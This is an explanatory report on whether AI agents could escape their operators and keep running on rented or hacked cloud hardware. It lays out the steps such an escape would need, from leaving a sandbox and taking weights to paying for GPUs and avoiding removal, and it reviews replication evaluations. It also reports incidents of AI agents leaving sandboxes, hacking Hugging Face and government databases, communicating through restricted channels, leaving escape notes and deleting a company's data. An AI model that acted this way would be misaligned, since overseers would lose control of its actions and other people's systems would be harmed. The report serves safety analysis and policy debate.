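# Whether an AI system could now escape its operators and run on the public cloud

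## What it would mean for an AI system to escape

In AI safety, an AI system escapes when it keeps running somewhere its operator cannot control it or switch it off. The operator is whoever runs the system, usually the company that trained it. The idea was mostly confined to thought experiments until AI systems could work at a computer for a day or more without supervision, and anyone with an account and a means of payment could rent powerful computers by the hour. Some researchers and company leaders now conclude that a system could soon leave its operator and keep itself running elsewhere. Others think this is far off, or that people are using the word "escape" for ordinary security failures, or that an AI system is more likely to slip out of control inside the company that built it. Much of the disagreement depends on which machines are doing what.

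### Where the model runs and where it acts

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Training produces a file of numbers, called the weights. For practical purposes that file is the model, because anyone who has it and enough hardware can run it, and a copy works as well as the original. The hardware is the expensive part. Large models need GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used one data-centre GPU for a fairly small model and two for a larger one, and the biggest models need more.

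Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access through an API, an interface over the internet. Customers send text to the company's servers, which run the model and send text back, so customers can use the model without receiving its weights. Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models.

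An agent is a model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to build one. A small program, called the scaffolding, sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of the kinds of action available. The model writes out some reasoning and then its next action. The scaffolding runs that action as a command on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on a larger one), adds the command and its result to the text, and sends all the text back to the model for the next step. The loop ends when the agent returns an answer or gets hopelessly stuck.

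The model runs on the AI company's GPUs, while its commands run on a virtual machine that may be in another building or country. A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which the agent is supposed to stay, such as a virtual machine with no internet connection. An agent that gets out of its sandbox can reach other computers, but the model's weights stay where they were, and the company can still stop the agent by cutting off the model's replies.

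Developers often put an agent's virtual machine on the public cloud, meaning computers that firms such as Amazon rent out over the internet to any customer. The public cloud is also the obvious place for a model to run after leaving its operator, because few other places have spare GPUs and will rent them to strangers.

### Four kinds of rogue activity

People often use "escape" more loosely. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* used it for agents that had got out of test environments and into other companies' systems, most prominently those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said that in the Hugging Face case its models had communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered third parties' systems. They could have done all of this while their weights stayed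 where they were. *…but have the weights left the server?* objected that nobody was asking whether the weights had moved, and called for OpenAI to demonstrate that no copy was running elsewhere, though it acknowledged that such a copy did not seem all that likely.

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut argues that people who lump these events together will overreact to some and underreact to others.

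Breaking in, or hacking, is unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do it all the time. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage at trillions of dollars a year but regards it as largely manageable, because defenders keep finding and patching security holes.

The newsletter was describing what this report calls a break-out, in which an agent acts outside its sandbox while its model still runs on the operator's computers. One event can be both a break-in and a break-out, as when an agent leaves its sandbox and then hacks another company.

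In a full escape, the model itself runs on computers its operator does not control, and the operator cannot switch it off. Insider infiltration corresponds to what this report calls a rogue internal deployment, in which copies of a model run inside the AI company's own data centres without the company's knowledge or control. The phrase comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which distinguishes the internal case from the external one, where stolen weights run on outside hardware.

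Sourbut says that breaking in and breaking out have already happened, with the attack on Hugging Face as the main example. He calls full escape and insider infiltration "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

The difference between a break-out and a full escape matters because it affects what the operator can do next. In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, offered the rule of thumb that you control a model if it is running on your servers. Once it runs on someone else's, Leike argued, you can write to the owners of those machines, but they may not answer or cooperate, and you are unlikely to stop the model quickly. The loss is also probably permanent, since copies and backups are easy to make and hard to track down. A rogue internal deployment is an exception to the rule, because you don't control the model even though it is on your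 servers. But the company still owns the hardware and can shut it off if it discovers the deployment.

### What a full escape requires

A full escape from a closed sandbox to rented or stolen machines needs five things, roughly in this order:

1. The agent leaves its sandbox and reaches the internet or its operator's internal network.
2. It has weights to run. If its operator keeps them private, it must copy them out, which is called self-exfiltration. If they are public, it can download them.
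3. It obtains computers with enough GPUs and memory for the model.
4. It pays for those computers, or holds them by theft.
5. It survives attempts at removal by its former operator, the cloud company, the owner of a hacked machine or the police.

A system can manage any one of these and fail at the next. For example, an agent that has left its sandbox but works through an API has no more access to its own weights than a customer has, because they are stored on other servers with separate defences. Air and colleagues tested self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. The Claude and GPT models they tested could not transfer their own weights, so the researchers gave them an open-weight model, Qwen, to install instead. Models that can copy themselves freely tend to be somewhat weaker than the most capable models, whose weights are usually guarded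 by a company.

An AI system that copies its weights also needs hardware to run them. Without suitable chips, the weights are just a very large file, which is why Air and colleagues counted a replication as successful only when the copy answered requests. The system could also lose a GPU server after getting one, because rent has to be paid and the owner of a hacked server may notice that it has slowed down. In the 2023 tests, Kinniment and colleagues supplied accounts and login details for most tasks, partly because their agents often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers. Setting up a model on a cloud account that a person has already opened and funded is much easier than getting the account.

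Survival is harder to reason about, and it depends on how far the earlier steps have gone. Leike's point about permanence rests on the assumption that copies multiply before anyone reacts. One copy on one rented machine with a billing record is much less likely to survive than a hundred copies spread across a dozen providers.

Other orders are also possible. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, points out that a rogue agent could publish its own weights. Other people would then download the model, find the computers and pay the bills, and nobody can recall a file once enough people have it. Goedecke accepts that the published model would not remember escaping, and that its copies need not share a goal or coordinate, but still thinks it fair to call this an escape. It meets the definition above, since the original operator can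 no longer turn the model off. But each copy would have a new operator who could turn that copy off. Control would pass from one company to many users, which is a different problem from a system that nobody controls.

People can take some of the steps too. A thief or a careless employee might put the weights online, and Leike noted that someone inside or outside a laboratory might instruct a model to copy itself out. The resulting system could be as hard to remove as one that escaped on its own.

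### The claim since 2023

The first serious attempt to test for any of this came from ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, which measures what AI systems can do. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates ARC Evals' proposal to July 2023. Kinniment and colleagues called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and scaffolding on new machines, improve itself, and change its approach when a strategy fails.

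They deliberately left getting away from the operator off that list, because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if somebody had already leaked or stolen the weights. They worried that past this threshold it becomes hard to say how bad things could get, because one would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years of running.

The researchers built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks, all of which they judged easier than replicating in the wild. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to setting up an open-weight model on a rented Amazon server and stealing a (consenting) student's login by email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but failed to recover when something went wrong. In one attempt to steal the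 login, which took more than a hundred actions, the agent researched a different person with the same name as its target and based the email on that research.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication. But they wrote that their tests gave little assurance about a next generation of models built with perhaps a hundred times the effective computing power, and that better training or scaffolding might get more out of the existing models. Because they tested models from early 2023, their results are very weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026.

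Leike's post, from the same year, focused on self-exfiltration. Leike thought an escaped model would probably fall behind, because competing with the leading laboratories takes a great many GPUs and world-class research skill. It might instead find an economic niche, quite possibly a criminal one, that covered its cloud bills. Leike expected this to cause chaos and harm, though not necessarily catastrophe. Leike's argument also implies that the tighter a laboratory's defences are, the more capable a model must be to get through them, and so the more damage it can do afterwards.

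Laboratories began writing the idea into their safety policies at about this time. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to what its models can do, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, no company had published such a policy before. Anthropic's version of the threat put more emphasis on attack skills. The test was whether a model could make real progress towards gathering resources, exploiting software flaws, deceiving people and surviving with no human stepping in to stop it.

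According to Air and colleagues, that first policy listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards. Version 2.0 made it only a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and version 3.0 dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic (2026) dates those versions to October 2024 and February 2026.

OpenAI made a similar change. When it tested GPT-4o on tasks of this kind, such as loading an open-weight model through a cloud account, its safety policy tracked "model autonomy" as a separate category. OpenAI reported a score of 0% over 100 trials, though the model completed some of the smaller steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split that category. AI self-improvement remained a tracked risk, for which OpenAI sets thresholds that a model may not pass without safeguards. Autonomous replication and adaptation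 moved to a list of research topics and no longer holds up a release, because OpenAI considered the threat model not yet mature enough.

The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* rejects this. It argues that guarding only against moves one can spell out in advance is bound to fail, and fails worst with a system that acts on its own.

The critic has a point, but OpenAI's definitions explain much of the change. OpenAI counts replication as a risk only if the resulting activity causes severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars lost, and only if that harm does not come through another tracked ability such as hacking. A model that funded its own servers through petty fraud would have escaped in the ordinary sense but would fall well short of that bar. The framework's cybersecurity section does cover one part of the problem, which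 is models that can get around sandboxing and monitoring. The demotion affects the other parts, which are obtaining computers, keeping them and evading removal. Neither company's reason for demoting replication was that tests had shown it to be impossible, so the demotions are weak evidence about what models can do.

These tests give no evidence about what models would do without such prompting. Kinniment and colleagues replaced their agents' refusals with sentences accepting the task, because they wanted to measure ability rather than inclination. Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate. Leike also distinguished ability from inclination, noting that a model that can copy itself out need not do so. Whether it would depends on its alignment, that is, whether it acts as its developers intend. The question about today's systems is therefore both which of the five steps they can take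 and whether anything would lead them to try.

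## The view that the means of escape are nearly in place

People who think a full escape is close usually point to steps that AI systems have already taken separately. Agents have left their sandboxes, broken into other companies' computers and, in experiments, installed working models on machines they hacked. They believe little now stops a single system from doing all of this in sequence.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described to the Associated Press how an AI system might escape (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). In his scenario, a system that bends the rules to accomplish its goals contacts a company that rents out computing power and finds a way to run there, on hardware controlled by the system rather than OpenAI. Then "there's no one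 to turn you off", Aguirre said, because either the system is paying for the service or "the people who are paying just don't know that you're there". From there it could spread by hacking more hardware or getting money such as Bitcoin.

Aguirre's chain covers the last three of the five steps that a full escape requires: getting computers, paying for them and surviving. It assumes that the agent is already online and has a model to install. The second assumption is a big one, because an agent that rents a computer is still "tethered to OpenAI", in Aguirre's phrase, until it has a model to run there.

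The chain is persuasive partly because it includes alternatives. The system can pay or go unnoticed, and it can hack or earn money. Stricter identity checks by cloud companies would close one route and leave the others open. The chain also requires little motive. Aguirre's system would have enough reason to escape if its operator's rules got in the way of a task, even if it did not value its freedom. He was less sure that an AI system would have its own reason to hack a hospital, and worried more that people would use such systems to do it for ransom or geopolitical ends.

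### Amodei's forecast

Unlike Aguirre, who described what could happen without saying when, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a time frame. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that obey a remote controller. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to keep rising if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. His window runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

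The forecast extrapolates from the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei thinks the agents in that incident behaved like a fanatical collective. Without being asked, they attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and they tried to hack the system that was grading their work. The attack did little damage, which Amodei attributes to the swarm's limited capabilities. He thinks a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could have caused a catastrophe. He also thinks the extra capability is coming fast, because AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly as a result of AI systems increasingly helping to build their successors.

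In Amodei's forecast, then, the botnet comes from a swarm about as misaligned as the one in the Hugging Face case but much better at hacking. The forecast gives an endpoint and a trend, but not the steps in between. It also differs from Aguirre's claim because it doesn't specify where the model would be running. Most hijacked computers could not run a large model, but they could carry out its commands. A swarm could therefore build the botnet without fully escaping, by seizing many machines while its weights stayed on the company's servers. The company could still cut off the model's replies, although malware already installed might keep working. The word "persistent" suggests that Amodei means something harder to remove, and a swarm that expected its operator to intervene would have good reason to move its model too.

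Amodei concludes from this that AI companies must slow, but not stop, making their models more capable. His plan asks each leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently as agents and researchers could have learned little from them. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work would now greatly reduce the risk.

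OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a slowdown at about the same time (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). By the end of the month, METR's president had testified at a US Senate hearing on rogue AI (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation based on the plan, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable.

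One can doubt the botnet forecast and still accept the plan to slow down, because Amodei's other main reason for slowing down is that self-improving AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that security experts doubted the forecast. I treat it as an informed judgement, because Amodei sees models before the public does. But he gives no probability, and "could be capable of" is a weaker claim than "will".

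### Replication as a point of no return

In November 2024, METR expanded its idea of autonomous replication in a threat model (an account of how a harm could come about) called rogue replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter that draws on METR's 2024 work, describes much the same abilities as METR had listed in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written their own threat models, called "model autonomy" and "self-proliferation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* compares these threat models with METR's and finds that they all treat self-replication as a core ability.

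The abilities on METR's list form a loop, in which money buys computing power, computing power runs copies, and the copies earn more money. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, written with Épiphanie Gédéon, Segerie (2024) treats the loop as a question of income. Suppose an agent can run on one GPU, which costs a dollar an hour. An agent that reliably earns 90 cents an hour runs out of money and stops. One that earns $1.50 covers its own rent and, in two hours, saves enough to rent a GPU for a copy's first hour, after which the copy can cover its own rent. A small increase in earning power could thus turn a system that dies out into one that multiplies. Segerie expects the number of copies to level off eventually, but thinks that even then they might resemble an endemic virus, always present somewhere and hard to eliminate.

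Segerie's larger claim is that the world is approaching a point of no return, partly because an escaped agent would be hard to remove. If the weights are public, anyone can download them and start the agent again. A copy could also lie dormant on a private computer while cloud companies cleaned their machines, and one remaining copy would be enough for the agent to spread again. Shutting down the internet to eliminate the last copy would do terrible damage, because so much of the world's supply of food and goods depends on it.

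Grey and Segerie also argue that copies which hide better, earn more or resist interference will replace those that don't, so the population will become better at surviving and spreading, whatever its makers intended. No copy has to plan this. But this kind of selection needs differences between copies, and exact copies of one set of weights have none to pass on. The differences would have to come from further training, changes to the scaffolding or instructions that one copy writes for the next. The argument therefore depends on "adaptation" as much as on "replication".

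Segerie thought the first replicating agents might be stupid enough for society to stop them, and did not expect them to kill everyone. For a system that could adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown, Segerie put the chance of a gradual, irreversible loss of control at 60%. Segerie guessed the timing at six months to five years from May 2024, so no later than spring 2029. Segerie's main proposal was a non-proliferation treaty agreed before such systems exist, since a later treaty could not recall them.

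### Having the parts and combining them

None of this shows that a system can escape today. Much of the writing on escape conflates the claim that each part can be done by some AI system with the claim that one system can do every part, in order, without help.

Grey and Segerie reported in 2025 that models could navigate websites to acquire computing resources, start machines on a cloud service, set up basic servers to run a model and write code that spreads itself. Models could also copy their own weights out of systems with simple security. One had persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. But the same models consistently failed at complex tasks with many steps, struggled to recover from errors and could not reliably set up working copies of themselves. Grey and Segerie identified the remaining barriers as passing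 identity checks, keeping a copy running and getting past realistic security, and thought models could overcome them within the next few generations.

They also cited METR's finding that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Autonomous replication was estimated to require handling tasks that last weeks. The gap has since narrowed considerably. Air and colleagues cite a METR estimate from 2026 that the length of task models can handle doubles roughly every four months. Sixteen months at that rate would bring GPT-5's figure to about 36 hours, close to a full working week. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would be about 11 hours. Both numbers are extrapolations, and a 50% success rate on tidy software tasks may not carry over to an agent that must also deal with suspicious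 cloud companies. Even so, the length of the job is now a much weaker reason to rule out escape.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, calls AI systems that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents". Much like Grey and Segerie, it concludes that the necessary abilities are emerging quickly, and that models can already copy themselves on the machine they run on but cannot yet copy themselves to outside infrastructure. That last point was already doubtful when the survey appeared, because Air and colleagues had shown a month earlier that agents could hack other machines and install working copies of an open-weight model on them.

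METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected that to change substantially in the following months.

People who hold this view make different claims. Aguirre raises the possibility that one system could combine the parts. Amodei predicts that systems somewhat better than those of September 2026 will be able to hack on an enormous scale. Segerie's argument is about what would follow if a system could replicate and adapt. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a stronger claim, but about a smarter-than-human AI. It argues that such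 a system would hide its plans until it had already escaped, perhaps by running smaller, more efficient copies of itself on stolen computers. This argument has little bearing on systems that still make obvious mistakes.

The gap between having the parts of an escape and combining them may be less reassuring than it seems, because AI companies run very large numbers of agents. Suppose an escape takes five steps and an agent has a 30% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, it completes all five about once in 400 attempts, and after 300 independent attempts the odds of at least one success are about even. In practice the attempts would not be independent. An identity check that stops one agent will probably stop its copies too, and a failed attempt may alert the operator. The calculation also counts only agents that try to escape, and most presumably never do.

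### What has to be true

Aguirre's chain depends on the system getting a capable model onto outside hardware, and on enough suitable hardware being within its reach. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, rejects the second condition. He told Ortutay that today's best models need massive data centres just to run, and that few places in the world could host them. If he is right, an escaped system would have to use a smaller model, which may or may not be capable enough to keep itself running.

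Amodei's forecast holds only if hacking ability grows faster than both alignment and defence. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix security holes, so a more capable swarm would also face better-protected targets, at least where defenders have enough time and money. Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to put such protections in place.

To reach Segerie's point of no return, an agent has to earn more than it costs to run, even while people try to stop it. It must also copy itself faster than cloud companies, police and the owners of hacked machines can remove the copies. Air and colleagues similarly write that after that point there would be "no single off switch" for a population of agents that nobody owns. They acknowledge that an agent acting on its own initiative faces barriers that a person deliberately releasing one does not.

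All three arguments need something to start the process. Air and colleagues point out that agents have already attempted to copy themselves, and to copy out their weights, in controlled tests, and that companies are training models to work more independently towards long-term goals. The premise with the least direct evidence is that such training would lead an agent to seek computers of its own when nobody had asked it to and its task did not require them.

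## The view that the incidents show weak security, not an AI able to live on its own

Sceptics attribute the same incidents to badly guarded software. Some deny that the agents did anything that deserves the word "rogue", and blame the companies that ran them. Others set blame aside and doubt that a model could keep itself running after leaving its operator. Either doubt could be right without the other, since a careless company could lose control of a system capable of surviving on its own, and even a thoroughly misaligned agent might have no computers to run on.

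### The case for negligence

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". Such agents learn partly by trial and error, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Misra said the agents communicated with each other because their training rewarded it. On this account, the agents didn't need an agenda of their own to behave as they did, and they got out because their sandboxes were "extremely lax". Misra thinks no security engineer would have let such a system run.

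Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Ortutay that the attack on Hugging Face was an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that OpenAI sidelined very basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *'Really embarrassing'* that Dominic White of Orange Cyberdefense also blamed the breach on embarrassingly basic flaws.

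There is good evidence of carelessness. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to a shared message board in late May and did nothing. The company acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed a server, and even then it rebuilt the machine without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks.

Hugging Face was also an unusually exposed target. Willison (2026) cites Martin Alderson's point that the site runs untrusted models and code through a great many interfaces, which gives an attacker far more openings than most services do. An agent that can break into Hugging Face may therefore fail against a bank or a cloud company.

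### The dispute over the word "rogue"

In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argues that "rogue" means independently deciding to do something prohibited, and that nobody seems to have prohibited what these agents did. His main examples come from later disclosures about OpenAI agents that got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones. The agents were doing fairly mundane data collection and turned to hacking when they struggled to get the data from websites. OpenAI could have told them not to hack, and Higgins infers from its failure to do so that it wanted to see whether they would. He thinks the word "rogue" lets the company shift responsibility onto its software.

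The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are looking into the Hugging Face attack. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators risk building OpenAI's defence for it if they concentrate on how the model behaved and neglect how managers designed its environment. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, similarly said in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that people at OpenAI decided to switch off certain safeguards for the test, and that the system followed the instructions it received.

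Some sceptics also see a commercial motive. Khlaaf says that talk of autonomy clears OpenAI of blame while making its models look extremely powerful. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, says in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that OpenAI has always told a story about how dangerous its models are, which investors hear as a story about how powerful they are. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

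This makes it reasonable to be suspicious of OpenAI's wording, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the event. NPR reported that Hugging Face had itself detected the intrusion and suspected an AI agent before learning that OpenAI was responsible.

Higgins's claim that nobody had prohibited anything is weaker for the Hugging Face attack than for the database cases. OpenAI had asked the models to find "complex attack paths", so it could hardly have forbidden hacking altogether, and it relied on the sandbox to keep the hacking inside the test. But Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, which evaluates AI models, said in *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) that the models "understood that OpenAI did not want them to break out" and did so anyway. If so, the models broke what an operator would consider a prohibition, even if their instructions didn't state it.

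*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had restricted this. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a reply to people who dismissed the incident, quotes a Reuters report that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. The Reuters report relies on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish a link to the Hugging Face attack.

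Part of the disagreement is over what counts as "going rogue." Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the attack an early example of an AI system going rogue, and stresses that it happened without any human's knowledge or approval. An agent can fit that description without disobeying an order. This broader definition is more useful for the question of escape, because a model that rented a server when nobody had forbidden it would be just as hard to switch off as one that did so against orders.

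The sceptics have a stronger case when they object to the more colourful language. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as three successive "AI civilisations". Ann Dooms, a professor whose column VUB published in translation, says OpenAI encouraged this framing. But descriptions can also make the agents sound too ordinary. Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, argued that an "agent swarm" is better understood as a strategy for managing prompts, in which one loop splits up a job and hands the pieces to other loops. Newport later added a note saying that this describes standard coding agents but gives a misleading impression of the Hugging Face attack.

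### Both causes at once

Weak security and a capable, wayward agent may both have caused the break-out, and Green's account contains evidence of each. OpenAI missed warnings, but it also faced agents that found and combined several zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the people responsible for the software. Prompt patching cannot fix a flaw that nobody knows about. This need not contradict White, since a basic flaw can stay unknown if nobody looks for it. A sceptic could rightly reply that good engineers expect unknown flaws and build further barriers behind the first one, but the sceptic would then be conceding that the agents were capable enough to make those barriers necessary.

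Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, makes the best case that the models' capability was also a cause. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that people in the field had been doing it for years. He thinks the models are now powerful enough for failures in a test to affect real systems. If labs ran similar tests for years without agents breaking into other companies, loose testing can't be the whole explanation. Colin Shea-Blymyer, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told NPR that the attack showed more autonomy than anyone had yet seen from a language model used for hacking.

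The negligence argument is also weak evidence that future systems will be contained. If Guerrero-Saade is entirely right, one of the best-funded AI companies in the world failed to contain a hacking system that it knew it was testing with reduced safeguards. That gives little reason to expect other operators to do better. The chance of an escape depends on the security that companies actually have, and weak security is common. Green notes that Anthropic and Google have had incidents of their own.

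Misra's explanation is also worrying, because if training rewarded the agents for things that OpenAI did not want, they may well do them again wherever they can get the same reward. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) compares the Hugging Face attack with two everyday failures. In one, an agent hit a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. In the other, an agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. All three systems completed their tasks, and the problem was that they did what they were trained to do. Misra's remark doesn't settle whether such behaviour could lead an agent to seek its own computers.

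Kapoor and Narayanan call their position a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They say the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, describes it as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and argues that this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. It rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species, which most stories about an AI living on its own depend on.

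The 2025 essay presents its thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. The incidents count somewhat against the description, because OpenAI lost control of its agents for a while. But *On the Loose* points out that OpenAI could still stop them, because their weights had stayed on its own computers. Much of what went wrong was ordinary carelessness, so the incidents give little reason to think that ordinary controls would fail if companies used them.

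### What an escaped model would lack

The other kind of sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that a model could survive on its own. Thickstun doubts it because, he claims, today's best models need massive data centres just to run.

This claim is probably too strong if taken literally. Running one copy of a model only for itself takes a small fraction of the data centre that a company needs to serve millions of customers, though that hardware is still expensive and specialised.

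Thickstun's argument therefore gets weaker as capable models get smaller. NPR described Chinese open models as cheaper than the leading American ones and almost as good, and Hugging Face used one to fight off the intrusion. An escaped agent could download such a model as easily as a defender can. The strength of the argument depends on the size of the smallest model that can do everything survival requires, and on how many poorly watched machines could run it. Few could if the model needs a rack of the newest chips, but a great many could if it fits on one ordinary GPU.

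Some experts also think the internet is too divided for bots to take over. Its computers run different software and belong to different owners, so a flaw that lets an attacker into one group of machines won't work on most of the others, and defenders can fix it while the attacker looks for the next one.

Against this, Ortutay recalls one cybersecurity firm's faulty update, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and businesses around the world in 2024. The internet depends on a few suppliers more than its variety suggests. But breaking many machines at once is easier than controlling them. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil distinguishes between the two in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity* (2026). She dismisses the usual stories of AI killing everyone because they assume agents that work seamlessly, whereas real agents make mistakes all the time. She still believes AI companies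 have built a tool that can take down the internet.

The variety of systems on the internet is a good objection to Amodei's forecast of a botnet that controls all of it, but a poor objection to escape, since a model needs only a few suitable machines to keep running. O'Neil's point about mistakes applies more directly. An agent in a test can fail repeatedly without consequence, but one hiding from its former operator may be shut down after a single conspicuous error.

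### Competing with stronger models

An escaped model that found GPUs to rent would have to earn the rent by competing with people who can also hire AI. Its earnings would depend less on how capable it was than on how it compared with the other models on offer. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could have made someone rich if they alone had had it in 2011, but a business built on it today would lose its customers to anyone using a current model. An escaped model would probably face a milder version of that problem, because it would be either an open-weight model or a copy of a leading model that its makers soon improved on. Its rivals would have newer models, cheaper hardware and the backing of companies or states.

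This makes Segerie's example of an agent that earns $1.50 an hour on a one-dollar GPU look optimistic. If an AI company could do the same work for 60 cents, because it buys hardware in bulk and keeps it busy with many customers' requests, competition would push the price towards 60 cents. The escaped agent would then lose up to 40 cents an hour, however skilled it was. Cheaper models would not help, because its competitors would get them too. Falling costs therefore weaken this argument much less than they weaken Thickstun's hardware argument.

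The competition argument is strong against an agent that supports itself by selling ordinary services, but much weaker against one that steals. An agent on stolen hardware pays no rent, so 60 cents an hour is all profit. Fraud and extortion don't depend on offering the lowest price for honest work, which is why Leike thought an escaped model might settle into a criminal niche. It would compete there with human criminals and states, some of them using better models, but it could survive without beating them, as plenty of crude malware does.

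### What would change the sceptics' minds

Thickstun has said the fear would be more realistic to him if there were "theoretical evidence" that one of these models could replicate itself on other systems. He imagined an operator shutting a model down in one place while it popped up in Russia. Air and colleagues had already shown self-replication by the time he spoke in September, but only with fairly small open-weight models, and Thickstun was talking about the smartest current ones. To fully meet his objection, someone would have to show one of those models, or a smaller one good enough to survive, replicating itself on machines that an escaped system could plausibly get.

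The other sceptics have not set such tests, but their arguments suggest some. Higgins would have reason to reconsider if OpenAI's records showed that an agent read an explicit ban on an action, noted it and went ahead. Guerrero-Saade, Khlaaf and White would have reason to do so if an agent broke out of a sandbox that outside security engineers had inspected beforehand and judged sound. Such a break-out would also count against the claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that control needs no breakthroughs.

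Misra's claim is harder to test, because one can explain almost any behaviour after the fact as something that training must have rewarded. Checking it would require the training records. If agents kept doing something that had never raised their scores, or had lowered them, that would be strong evidence against his explanation.

Researchers could test the competition argument without waiting for an escape by giving an agent a rented GPU and a small, legally obtained budget, leaving it alone for several months and seeing whether it covers its costs. If many people could make a steady income by running agents this way, an escaped model probably could too.

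## The view that the danger lies inside the AI company

A model that left its operator would have to find and pay for GPUs and compete with newer models. It would avoid all of this by staying, because the company has the best hardware, the weights and the next models, and pays the bills.

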